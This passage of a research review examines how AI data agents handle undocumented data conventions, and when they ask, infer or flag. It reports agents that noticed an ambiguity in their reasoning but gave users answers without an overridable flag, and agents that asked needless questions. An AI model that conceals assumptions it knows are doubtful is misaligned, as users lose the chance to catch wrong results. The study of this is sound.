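|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database only | 13.9 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 37.0 |
| Empty lookup | 19.3 | 22.6 | 38.0 | 51.2 |
| Manual in the prompt | 22.9 | 42.9 | 23.8 | 50.3 |
| Full lookup | 55.1 | 56.6 | 68.4 | 77.4 |

Adding the empty tools raised accuracy by 0 to 15 points, and filling in the definitions raised it by another 26 to 36 points. Ye concludes that the content matters most and that companies should write down what their columns mean before building anything elaborate to deliver those definitions.

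The low scores with the manual in the prompt are more surprising, since those agents also had the NULL rule. Ye examined the queries agents submitted for questions requiring six particular conditions, including the NULL rule. With full lookup, the four models included all six conditions in 39%, 65%, 55% and 98% of cases, in the order of the table. With the manual in the prompt, they did so in 3% to 9%. Ye argues that a rule is easier to apply when the agent has just looked it up than when it sits in the middle of a long prompt. Extra documentation had a mixed effect in DiscRun-Bench too.

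However, the two conditions differed in content as well as delivery. Ye's definitions included SQL for the fee rules with the NULL condition already written in, while the manual describes that condition in prose. The definitions also explained the empty lists. Ye acknowledges that these clarifications may account for part of the advantage, and that isolating their effect would take a fifth condition. The study is therefore strong evidence that well-prepared definitions help, but weaker evidence that looking up a text works better than reading the same text in a prompt.

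The gain also appeared only on questions about fees, which made up 294 of the 332 hard questions in the main comparison. On the others, full lookup had no detectable advantage over the manual. Ye ran each model once, and in a near-repeat with GLM about 23% of the questions switched between right and wrong, although overall accuracy hardly changed. DABstep's answers are secret, so Ye reconstructed most of them from published leaderboard entries. Official grading of the GLM runs on all 378 hard questions gave 51.9% for full lookup and 18.8% for the manual. This confirms the gap, though the reconstructed scores are a few points too high.

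Agents that found a definition did not always apply it correctly. Ye turned the written definitions into database views (stored queries), which gave the right answer to 176 of the hard questions. Agents with full lookup therefore had access to everything they needed to answer those questions. GLM answered 60.8% of them correctly and GPT-5.6 answered 94.9%. GPT-5.6 correctly answered only 56.1% of the questions that required further reasoning with the same rules, such as working out the effect of a fee change.

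### DABstep scores from 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, the best model Egg and colleagues tested, o4-mini, correctly answered 14.55% of the hard questions and 76.39% of the easy ones. The researchers noticed that agents handled explicit rules, such as a formula in the manual, fairly well, but often failed when a rule was only implied or when they had to combine several rules. Some agents started calculating before they had read the section that defined the terms.

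Scores have risen steeply since then. Ye reports that in September 2026 the leading validated entry, from NVIDIA, scored 89.95% on the hard questions, and the second, from OceanBase, scored 87.57%. In July 2026 the database company MotherDuck reported that Gemini 3 Flash, using the company's documentation system, answered 418 of 419 held-out questions.

These figures show that a system can encode DABstep's conventions reliably, but not that an agent could work out a new company's conventions from its files. NVIDIA's developers prepared helper functions in advance and checked them against the benchmark's correct answers. Such preparation helps a lot because the 450 questions are variations on 113 basic ones, and 12 of those account for half the benchmark. Named entries that only gave a model the manual scored about 20% to 26%, including 22.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6's 50.3% in Ye's test suggests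 that newer models have improved at this too, though it comes from the more generous grading.

### Definitions that conflict with ordinary usage

DABstep's NULL rule is hard partly because it contradicts what NULL means almost everywhere else. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a similar conflict in a task where models had to use a familiar word or symbol in a newly defined sense. The smallest model in every family did better than chance, but in over half the families the largest model scored at or below chance. The proposed explanation was that larger models become more confident in the usual meaning.

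Political scientists face this problem when they ask a model to sort texts by a codebook, because the category names are ordinary words with special definitions. Halterman and Keith ran two tests with a codebook on political violence in Pakistan. One replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", and the other shuffled the names so that each appeared above another category's definition. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse in both tests, which indicates that they had relied on the names. With a codebook on party manifestos, Mistral assigned a sentence about education funding to the welfare category, although that category's definition excludes education.

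Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested how models respond when a codebook's definitions are reassigned to different label names. If the definition of a march appears under "rally", a model that follows the codebook should label a march "rally". The researchers counted how often models did this and how often they gave the original label.

| Texts | Mistral 7B: new definition | Mistral 7B: original label | Llama 3.3 70B: new definition | Llama 3.3 70B: original label |
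|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 0% | 49.5% |

In the remaining cases, the models chose some other category or gave an invalid answer. The Mistral figures average ten reshufflings with 1,000 texts per dataset. The Llama figures are less precise because they come from one reshuffling and 200 texts.

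Training Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on texts that people had already labelled made them more accurate under the normal codebook. But when the definitions changed, both models gave the original labels even more often than without training, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Examples in the prompt also affected the results. When Mishra and colleagues reassigned every definition and showed Mistral similar texts with their old labels, it scored about 0.02 against the new definitions, where 1 is perfect. When they relabelled the examples to match the new definitions, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. An agent working from a revised codebook should therefore look for examples coded under the revised rules, because older ones could lead it back to the previous definitions.

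Shuffled definitions are a harsher test than most local conventions, which narrow or extend a word's meaning rather than replace it. Mishra and colleagues also used only open-weight models released in 2024 or earlier. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) gives a reason to expect some difficulty in later models too. It traces strong prior conceptions to every stage of training and warns that they can conflict with users' definitions.

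Still, models can follow a redefinition in simple cases. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) tested this by telling a model that "letter" means "mouse" and giving it a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. The probability of a completion that followed the new definition rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the ordinary completion fell from 18% to 2%.

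Ye's DABstep study provides the best evidence for recent models on realistic work. GPT-5.6 nearly always wrote the full set of fee conditions when it could look up the definitions, but seldom did so with the manual in its prompt. It can clearly use a meaning of NULL that contradicts the ordinary one, but having a definition somewhere in its context doesn't guarantee that it will. The ready-written SQL makes it hard to tell how well GPT-5.6 would have done with a short prose definition.

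### Knowledge that is not in the data

Some meanings are not in the files at all. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), Ma, Shankar and colleagues spent about two months interviewing six enterprises that were building data agents and analysing their answers. A recurring difficulty was that questions required knowledge "not inferable from the data alone".

A company that sells project-management software gave the question "Which deals are 'at risk'?" as an example. The company counted a deal as at risk if its probability of success was below 50% and it was due to close within 30 days, or if the customer had billing problems or was using the product less. An agent could find all the relevant columns and still be unable to work out that definition from them. It could easily invent a sensible definition and return a convincing list of the wrong deals.

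Ma and colleagues also put expert knowledge in this category, such as the need to calculate a share's volatility from prices adjusted for splits and dividends. A model may well have learned that in training, but it has no general source for one company's 30-day limit. This difference matters when interpreting results from their Data Agent Benchmark, in which 62% of the 104 questions require domain knowledge. The enterprises' own data was confidential, so they built the benchmark from public datasets, and it can't fully reproduce the problem of private definitions.

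The agents received a description of each database and a file of special definitions and warnings about faults in the data, provided as hints. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%, averaged over five attempts. Removing the hints lowered Gemini's accuracy by four points but raised Claude's by two and GPT-5.5's by one.

The effect was small partly because each hint file covered a whole dataset, so some hints were irrelevant to some questions. In one case, an agent had the correct answer, then read a warning about damaged identifiers that applied only to other questions. The agent concluded that its answer must be wrong and replaced it with an incorrect one. The warning was useful on US government spending data, where agents without it never discovered that the identifiers were damaged, did less checking and gave wrong answers. An agent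 that finds a documented convention therefore also has to establish which columns and questions the convention covers.

### When to stop looking

To test whether the evidence settles a convention, an agent can ask whether a second competent reader would draw the same meaning from it. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook that often failed this test. Coders used it to sort statements about European summits into categories such as claiming credit and shifting blame. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap, but Tai and Li suggest that part of the convention lay in the original team's training and discussions and was never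 written down. An agent with only the codebook is in the same position as the independent coders.

One method for reviewing disagreements between a model and human coders can help an agent decide when to stop reading. The reviewer reads five to ten of the disputed texts alongside the codebook. If the written rule clearly supports one label, that settles the disagreement. If the rule is incomplete or contradictory but the underlying concept is clear, the reviewer can clarify the rule. But if a decision would require a criterion that the concept does not contain, more reading won't help, and someone with authority over the codebook has to choose.

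An agent usually has no second reader, but it can write down the strongest competing interpretation and look for evidence that rules it out. The NULL rule passes this test because the manual states it. The empty lists in the fee table also pass, because reading them literally would leave rules that apply to nothing. "At risk" fails because the sales data are compatible with many definitions. Region code 9 also fails if the only evidence is a sales total that would be the same whether the code meant "abroad" or "unknown".

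The imagined reader has to know the field. When Gomm and colleagues first asked people to judge whether questions were ambiguous, their disagreements often came from differences in what they knew about the subject. A second run of the same model is a poor substitute for such a reader, because both runs share the same default assumptions, which can make their answers match even when they are wrong. On the NexPay question, the agent with no documentation and the agent with the manual in its prompt both dropped the NULL rows and got the same wrong fee to six decimal places.

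## Choosing between asking, inferring and flagging

An agent that can't settle a convention from the evidence has to ask, flag its most likely interpretation or stay silent. A question takes up the user's time, a flag makes the answer longer, and silence can leave a serious error unnoticed. The agent can choose by estimating how much each option would inconvenience or harm the user on average.

### The cost comparison

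The comparison uses six quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the agent's preferred reading is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if it is wrong and nobody notices.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including any delay.
- *f* is the cost of writing and reading a flag.
- *d* is the chance that the reader catches the error from the flag.
- *r* is the cost of repairing an error that the reader has caught.

Proceeding silently has an expected loss of *qL*. Asking has a loss of *c*, whatever *q* is, as long as the answer is reliable. Flagging always has a loss of *f*. If the reading is wrong, flagging also adds a loss of *r* if the reader catches the error, which happens with probability *d*, or *L* if the reader misses it. The expected loss from flagging is therefore *f* + *q*(*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*).

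Suppose that an unnoticed error wastes 100 minutes of people's time, a question takes 5 minutes, a flag takes 1, a repair takes 10, and readers catch 60% of flagged errors. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the choice depends on *q*.

| Chance that the reading is wrong | Silent | Ask | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.23 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 10.2 |

Flagging has a lower expected loss than silence when *q* exceeds *f* / (*d*(*L* − *r*)), here 1/54, or about 0.019. Asking has a lower expected loss than flagging when *q* exceeds (*c* − *f*) / (*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*), here 4/46, or about 0.087. The agent therefore only needs to judge whether its chance of being wrong is below about one in fifty, above about one in eleven, or in between.

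The agent can often learn something about *L* by running the calculation under each reading. In the file of ten incomes, the two readings of 99 give means of 40 and 51.8. That gap may be harmless on a slide about a general trend but serious in a decision about who qualifies for a benefit.

Inference comes before this comparison because it can lower *q*. Suppose a search of the project folder takes *k* minutes and has a chance *s* of settling the meaning. Searching first and asking only if the search fails takes *k* + (1 − *s*)*c* minutes on average, which is less than *c* whenever *k* is less than *sc*. If a question takes 5 minutes and the search has an even chance of success, any search shorter than 2.5 minutes is worth trying. Trail of Bits' *Ask Questions If Underspecified*, a security company's instruction file for coding agents, similarly rules out questions when "a quick, low-risk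 discovery read can answer the missing details".

### How circumstances change the choice

The comparison fails if the agent hasn't noticed the ambiguity, because it then acts as if *q* were 0 and silence seems to carry no risk. With the invented time figures, silence at the 39% to 63% error rates that Stoisser and colleagues measured would waste an average of 39 to 63 minutes per task, compared with 5 for a question. A more thorough inventory can help the agent notice the ambiguity, which a better decision rule can't do.

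Even when the agent has noticed the ambiguity, the best option depends on the other five quantities. The table gives the range of *q* in which each option is best after a change to the original example.

| Situation | Silent | Flag | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Below 0.019 | 0.019 to 0.087 | Above 0.087 |
| Reader seldom catches errors (*d* = 0.2) | Below 0.05 | Never | Above 0.05 |
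| User is away (*c* = 50) | Below 0.019 | Above 0.019 | Never |
| Error also harms other people (*L* = 1,000) | Below 0.002 | 0.002 to 0.010 | Above 0.010 |
| Action is hard to undo (*L* = 1,000, *r* = 900) | Below 0.005 | Never | Above 0.005 |

Readers may miss errors if a report contains too many flags. Suppose an agent adds nine notes about readings that are almost certainly right, and this lowers *d* from 0.6 to 0.2. For a flagged reading with a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected time lost then rises from 3.3 to 5.1 minutes, slightly more than if the agent had stayed silent. The nine extra notes also take more time than they save. An agent that flags everything to be safe can therefore do more harm than one that flags only the doubtful readings. With the other values unchanged, if *d* is below about 0.22, there is no value of *q* at which flagging loses the least time.

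When the user is away, stopping to ask a question delays the work. If the agent is working overnight and won't get an answer until morning, flagging the assumption is usually better, provided the user reads the flag before relying on the result. The exception is an action the agent can't undo, such as deleting records or emailing customers. A flag does little good after such an action, so the agent should ask first, finish what it safely can, and leave that step until someone answers.

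Losses to third parties are easy to leave out of *L* because the user doesn't bear them. An agent that misreads a code in a hospital file may waste an hour of the analyst's time and do a patient much greater harm. If *L* covers only the analyst's hour, the agent will ask too rarely. The patient will also never see the flag, so its value depends on whether the analyst, who may not be affected by the error, notices it.

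Asking also takes up more time on average if the answer may be wrong. If the user gives the wrong meaning 5% of the time and nobody notices, asking uses an average of 5 + 0.05 × 100, or 10 minutes. Asking is then better than flagging only when *q* is above about 0.2. People misremember codes, so a question is most useful when it goes to someone who knows the convention.

An answer is worth more when later jobs can reuse it. If the same file feeds a monthly report, one question can prevent the same mistake twelve times a year. At *q* = 0.05, not asking loses 60 minutes a year on average, while asking still takes 5 minutes if the agent records the answer where later runs will find it.

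### The value of information

In decision theory, an answer's value of information is the expected loss from the best choice without the answer, minus the expected loss from the best choice with it. In the original example, a perfect answer removes the whole risk. At *q* = 0.2, the best choice without asking is to flag, which has an expected loss of 10.2 minutes. The answer is therefore worth 10.2 minutes, and the agent should spend 5 to get it. At *q* = 0.05, the answer is worth only 3.3 minutes, so the agent should flag.

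The agent doesn't know what the user will say, so it has to average over the possible answers. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) uses this idea to rank clarifying questions about a written post. For each question, the method multiplies the probability of each possible answer by that answer's usefulness and adds up the results. Usefulness means how much more complete the answer would make the post, so the score doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake.

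The cost of a mistake matters most when an agent has several possible questions. Suppose the user asks for the "typical" income in the ten-row file. The agent now has doubts about both the code and the word "typical", and it considers three calculations, with invented probabilities and losses:

| What the user wants | Probability | Loss if the agent delivers the mean without the 99s |
|---|---|---|
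| Mean without the 99s | 0.5 | 0 |
| Median without the 99s | 0.3 | 5 |
| Mean with the 99s | 0.2 | 100 |

Asking what the code 99 means would avoid an expected loss of 0.2 × 100, or 20. Asking whether the user wants the mean or the median would avoid 0.3 × 5, or 1.5. The agent should ask about the code, even though it is more likely to be wrong about the average.

A method that chooses questions only by how much they reduce uncertainty would make the opposite choice. *CLAIM* (2026) describes one such method. Several language models answer the user's query, and a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. For each candidate question, the models then answer again with a simulated user's reply to it, and the program picks the question that lowers the entropy most. In the income example, the question about the code would lower it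 by 0.72 bits and the question about the average by 0.88, so the program would ask about the average.

Measuring uncertainty is practical because the agent doesn't have to estimate how harmful a mistake would be. It can also lead to better questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that models without a measure of uncertainty tend to ask generic, safe questions that provide little information. Under the paper's proposed method, the agent asks only if it expects the answer to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its use of tools.

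*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes the stakes directly in the decision to ask. Its agent compares the expected gain from a question with the mental effort it demands of the user, and the method needs no task-specific tuning. It was tested on the guessing game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility when questions carried a high penalty. This supports weighing stakes against effort, but none of the four tasks involved undocumented codes in someone's data, where the agent may have little idea how serious an error would be.

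Some systems limit the number of questions instead of penalizing each one. An agent described in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) can ask a fixed number of questions, after which it receives an instruction to answer. Its instructions also limit it to questions that would help substantially. This restriction is necessary because a limit alone gives the agent no reason to hold back minor questions, and an agent that has used up its questions on small matters can't ask about a serious one it discovers later.

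### Structured uncertainty

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose questions for agents that use software tools. Each tool has a schema, a formal list of the details it needs and the values it accepts. A flight-booking tool, for example, might need a destination, a date and one of three cabin classes. The method tracks uncertainty about these details instead of judging how ambiguous the user's sentence is as a whole.

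A language model first proposes several tool calls and marks any missing details as unknown. A program then gives each call a certainty score by multiplying one number for each detail. A known detail counts as 1, an unknown detail with *n* possible values counts as 1/*n*, and an unknown detail with unlimited values counts as 0.0001. If the user has given the destination and date but not which of three cabin classes they want, the score is 1 × 1 × 1/3. The agent acts immediately if its best call scores above a set threshold.

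Otherwise, the model writes candidate questions, and the program estimates how much each would improve the agent's chance of making the right call. For each question, it groups the possible calls by the answer they imply, adds the highest score from each group, and subtracts the highest score overall. For the three income calculations, the question about the code gives (0.5 + 0.2) − 0.5 = 0.2, and the question about the average gives (0.5 + 0.3) − 0.5 = 0.3. This method would also ask about the average, because it treats every wrong call as equally bad.

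The program subtracts a penalty from this value for each earlier question about the same detail. The agent asks the highest-scoring question and removes the possible values that the answer rules out. It stops when the best remaining question would add less than a tenth of its current highest certainty, or when it reaches the question limit. The penalty discourages repetition but doesn't account for the user's time, so a first question about a trivial detail carries no penalty even if the user is asleep.

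Suri and colleagues tested the method, which they call SAGE-Agent, on ClarifyBench, their benchmark of tasks in document editing, vehicle control, share trading, travel and file management. A language model plays the user, answering questions and making follow-up requests. Some tasks leave out necessary details, some include everything, and others ask for something impossible. The table compares SAGE-Agent with two other agents. One was an ordinary agent with a tool for asking questions, and the other also received the schemas in its prompt. All three ran on GPT-4o. Coverage is the percentage of tool calls that were correct in every detail.

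| Agent | Coverage, details missing | Questions per task | Coverage, nothing missing | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 42.9 | 2.68 | 61.2 | 2.15 |
| Agent with schemas | 55.7 | 2.56 | 68.1 | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7 | 1.39 | 71.7 | 1.08 |

The reduction in questions is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. SAGE-Agent asked about half as many questions as the agent with schemas, but its coverage was only about four points higher, and results varied widely from task to task. Part of the reduction came from the penalty on repetition. In a smaller comparison of 70 tasks of each kind, adding the penalty cut the number of questions by 18% to 27% and hardly affected accuracy.

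SAGE-Agent still asked about one question per task when nothing was missing. Suri and colleagues describe this as approaching the ideal of zero, and each task did include two or three follow-up requests on average. But a user who has given every detail would reasonably see that question as a waste of time. With the smaller model Qwen2.5-14B, the method asked 0.93 questions per task. Both that model and the larger one are now old, and newer models might need less help to avoid such questions.

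The method's main attraction is that it separates what Suri and colleagues describe as uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the model predicts. A model can predict the same cabin class every time because that class is common in its training data, even though the user never chose one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes confidence in an action from uncertainty about the request, and reports that separating them in the prompt improved models' use of clarifying questions on several benchmarks. The distinction matters for estimating *q* because an agent can be sure that its code calculates a mean correctly and still have no good reason to think that 99 is an income.

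Local conventions are harder to fit into this method, since a data file has no schema listing the possible meanings of region code 9. The agent would have to write the list itself, perhaps "abroad", "unknown" and "not given", and the correct meaning might not be on it. The method would then give each meaning a probability of one third. Evidence could remove a meaning from the list but couldn't make one more likely than another. For example, if most orders with code 9 had domestic postcodes, "abroad" would be less likely but still possible, so the agent would need to estimate how likely each meaning is instead of just counting the options.

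### Developers' instructions

AI companies publish guidance on these choices both in documents that describe how a model should behave in general and in prompting guides, which give developers sample instructions to adapt for their own products.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) belongs to the first kind and describes the trade-off in terms close to the cost comparison. The model should weigh "the risk of acting with incomplete information against the cost of asking". When a user's intent is unclear, it should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, stating assumptions" and asking questions as appropriate. When working as an agent, it should be more cautious and try to minimise irreversible costs from a misunderstanding.

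OpenAI also wants the model and the user to agree on limits before a long task, including what the model may spend and when it must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model lists its plan in a single message before booking, including a $4,000 budget and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights. The user can correct any of these before any money is spent, which makes *r* very small. OpenAI also warns against constant confirmations, because they "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". A user with that habit would approve the model's wrong readings too.

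The rules differ in how easily a developer can change them. The section on stating assumptions and asking questions is a guideline, so a developer can override it, even implicitly. The rules on agreed limits and side effects are fixed. Only explicit instructions can override the honesty section, under which the model should be open about "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". By that standard, an agent that has noticed an important ambiguity should disclose its interpretation even if the developer prefers few questions.

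OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concentrate on teenagers, false premises and clarity about what models can do, and neither mentions a change to the rules on assumptions and questions. Models don't always meet the standard set in the Model Spec, which OpenAI described in March 2026 as partly a target for future behaviour.

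The company's prompting advice leans more towards going ahead. OpenAI's 2025 guide to coding with GPT-5 includes a sample instruction that begins "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions". The agent should choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it afterwards. The stated reason is that the agent can always adjust later, which amounts to assuming that *r* is low. That is often true of code, where a developer can inspect and reverse a change, but less often true of an average already in a published report.

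OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, is more careful. One sample prompt tells the model to "Make reasonable, reversible assumptions to carry work forward and state them". Another limits requests for clarification to four situations: a significant change in the scope of the task, a concrete obstacle, a decision the user needs to make, and an irreversible or destructive action. OpenAI explains that without such prompts, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. A developer whose agent already rushes ahead would therefore have less reason to copy them.

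The case for this policy is strong when users read the flags and can easily undo the work. If readers caught 95% of errors in the original example, asking would be better than flagging only when *q* exceeded about 0.28. The experience of Cursor, which makes a code editor, is consistent with this. According to The Decoder, its team found that GPT-5 asked unnecessary questions, and reduced the interruptions by telling the model more about users' preferences and how users could undo or reject changes. The model then began to make changes and submit them for review. But a data analyst's client may have no comparable way to review each choice, and a client who doesn't know what code 9 means can't correct a wrong reading flagged in a note.

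Anthropic puts less weight on fixed rules, writing in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". It wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to construct any suitable rule itself, and to act well in cases that no rule covers. This suits local conventions, because nobody can list in advance every one that the model should ask about. But users can't easily predict when the model will ask, and developers have no simple test of whether it should have asked. OpenAI's four situations are easier to check, although deciding what "the user needs to resolve" takes judgment too.

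The companies also give developers different ways to handle the wait for an answer. Anthropic's agent documentation describes a tool called AskUserQuestion, which Claude uses to write a question and a set of possible answers. The application shows them to the user, and the agent pauses until it gets a reply. *Seeing like an agent* explains that Anthropic built the tool to improve Claude's ability to ask questions. Pausing prevents the agent from basing hours of work on an interpretation the user would reject, but it leaves the agent idle if nobody is there to answer.

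OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 describes an optional tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. This can greatly reduce the delay a question causes. If 3 of the 5 minutes in the original example were delay, removing them would lower *c* to 2, and asking would be better than flagging once *q* exceeded about 0.022 instead of 0.087. But if every later step depends on the meaning of a code, the agent will soon have to wait anyway.

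Anthropic's documentation treats permission to use a tool separately from clarifying questions, and the distinction matters for misread codes. Asking permission to delete files protects the user from a destructive action, but it wouldn't stop an agent from averaging the two 99s, because that calculation only reads the file. OpenAI's instruction to stop before irreversible actions wouldn't prevent it either. An agent can follow such rules and still deliver a mean of 51.8 unless it recognises that the user should decide what 99 means.

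## Whether agents ask when they should

To measure how often agents recognise that a decision belongs to the user, researchers need tasks with a known missing fact, a known correct answer and, ideally, a way for the agent to obtain that fact.

### The paired-task design

Researchers usually start from an existing benchmark in which every task is complete. They make a second version of each task by deleting a fact or replacing it with something vague, and score both versions in the same way. If an agent does worse on the second version, the missing or vague fact is the likely reason. Comparing the two versions also shows whether the agent asks more often when a task is incomplete. An agent that asks on 95% of the incomplete tasks and 95% of the complete ones is not asking selectively.

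Many experiments add a third condition that lets the agent question a clarification oracle, an automated stand-in for the user that answers truthfully from stored facts. This condition shows how much of the lost performance an answer can restore. Some researchers also score the questions separately from the finished work, because an agent that guesses correctly would otherwise look as good as one that asked. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), for example, coding agents question a simulated client before they build anything. They get one score for clarifying the requirements and another for whether the software passes every acceptance test.

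### Unclear targets and unclear metrics

Stoisser and colleagues built 112 task pairs for Ambig-DS. In 51 pairs, the incomplete version hides which column to predict, as in the bicycle rental example. In the other 61, it hides the metric, the formula used to score the predictions.

The first group needs a decoy column that is as believable as the real target. To make one, the researchers took input columns only weakly correlated with the target, put them on a common scale and added them up to give each row a score. They then assigned the target's own values to the rows in order of score, with the smallest value going to the row with the lowest score. For example, if three rows have targets of 10, 20 and 30 and scores of 2.1, −0.4 and 0.7, their decoy values are 30, 10 and 20. Finally, they added noise to the decoy's order until a standard prediction program predicted both columns about equally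 well.

On seven of the 51 tasks, the program's scores for the two columns differed by more than 0.10, and by as much as 0.30. But the researchers also tried six ways of guessing the real target, including asking strong language models. The success rates ranged from 49% to 63%, and none was statistically distinguishable from a coin toss. The researchers had also renamed the input columns to codes such as "f_01", which removed clues that a real file would usually contain.

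Each agent worked under three conditions: the complete task, the ambiguous task with no way to ask, and the ambiguous task with the chance to ask one question of up to 50 words before it started modelling. In the third condition, Claude Haiku 4.6 acted as the oracle and answered only what the agent had literally asked. The table gives the results for unclear targets, scored from 0 to 1.

| Model | Score, complete | Score, ambiguous | Score, one question allowed | Wrong column, ambiguous | Wrong column, one question allowed |
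|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |

The wrong-column rates of 39% to 63% come from the condition in which the agents could not ask, so they don't show whether agents ask when they can. Most of the errors disappeared when the agents were allowed one question. GPT-5.4 still chose the wrong column on 24% of the tasks, although it asked a question on 94% of them when told that it could. In many of the tasks it got wrong, it must have asked about something else or misused the answer.

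Knowledge from training could also mislead an agent. On the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash assumed that the two unnamed columns were the original dataset's fields for casual and registered customers, and predicted their sum. Its score fell from 0.937 on the complete task to 0.692, and returned to 0.937 when the oracle named the target.

Hiding the metric lowered scores less. For example, one task asks whether aerial photographs contain a cactus, and the agent can't tell from the edited instructions whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels. Across the 61 tasks, scores fell by 0.04 to 0.09, and asking one question recovered nearly all of the loss. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of runs optimised a plausible but wrong metric.

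A further 8% to 49% made no real attempt at a model and submitted something like a constant or a copy of the sample file. Stoisser and colleagues also count these as silent failures caused by ambiguity. That seems too broad, because for four of the five models the share hardly changed when the agent could ask. GPT-5.4 Nano's, for instance, fell from 49% to 46%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 improved much, from 21% to 5%.

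### Two instructions about asking

The researchers then varied the instructions about asking questions. Under the permissive instruction, the agent could ask one question or write "NONE". The conservative instruction added that the agent should ask only if the prompt and data could not settle the matter, and that unnecessary questions would be penalised. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked, followed by the percentage of complete tasks on which it asked, so a perfect agent would score 100 / 0.

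| Model | Target, permissive | Target, conservative | Metric, permissive | Metric, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

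On tasks about metrics, GPT-5.4 asked questions on 100% of the ambiguous tasks and 87% of the complete ones under the permissive instruction, but never asked under the conservative one. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked equally often on ambiguous and complete metric tasks under both instructions, so whether it asked did not indicate whether anything was missing. Most of the unnecessary questions were about stylistic preferences or were requests for modelling advice.

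Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents lack a reliable internal sense of when something is missing, and that prompting can't replace it. The table supports this for most of the models, but less clearly for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the conservative instruction, that model never asked an unnecessary question, and asked on 94% of the tasks with an unclear target and 70% of those with an unclear metric.

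The zeros for metrics also need careful interpretation, because an agent can build a reasonable model without knowing the metric. GPT-5.4 happened to optimise the right one in 72% of its runs on ambiguous tasks. When an agent's instructions penalise unnecessary questions, it can reasonably proceed on a sensible default, but not mentioning that default is harder to justify.

### Noticing a gap without telling the user

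An agent that delivers the wrong column may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have noticed and guessed. To find out which, Stoisser and colleagues had a language model classify the trace and the final answer of each ambiguous run separately. An answer counted as having an overridable flag only if it named the choice and invited the user to change it. These are the percentages for tasks with an unclear target:

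| Model | Trace names the gap | Trace hints at it | Answer has an overridable flag | Answer only names the choice | Answer mentions no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0 | 52 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 44 | 0 | 12 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 46 | 0 | 56 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 28 | 4 | 65 | 30 |

Gemini 3 Flash explicitly named the gap in 64% of its traces but never invited the user to choose the other column. No model offered that choice in more than 4% of its answers. Many answers stated which column the agent had used, so a user who knew the data well could have caught the error. But a user less familiar with the data who reads "I trained the model on val_1" has no reason to suspect that val_2 was just as plausible.

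The agents had some excuse. The prompt asked for a file of predictions rather than a report, so nothing drew attention to the closing message.

When a metric was unclear, the agents seem not to have noticed. Four of the five models never acknowledged the gap in their traces, and Gemini 3 Flash hinted at it in 9% of its traces. The remedy would therefore differ between the two kinds of task, since agents that have already written down the ambiguity need to report it, and agents that never noticed it need to search better for gaps.

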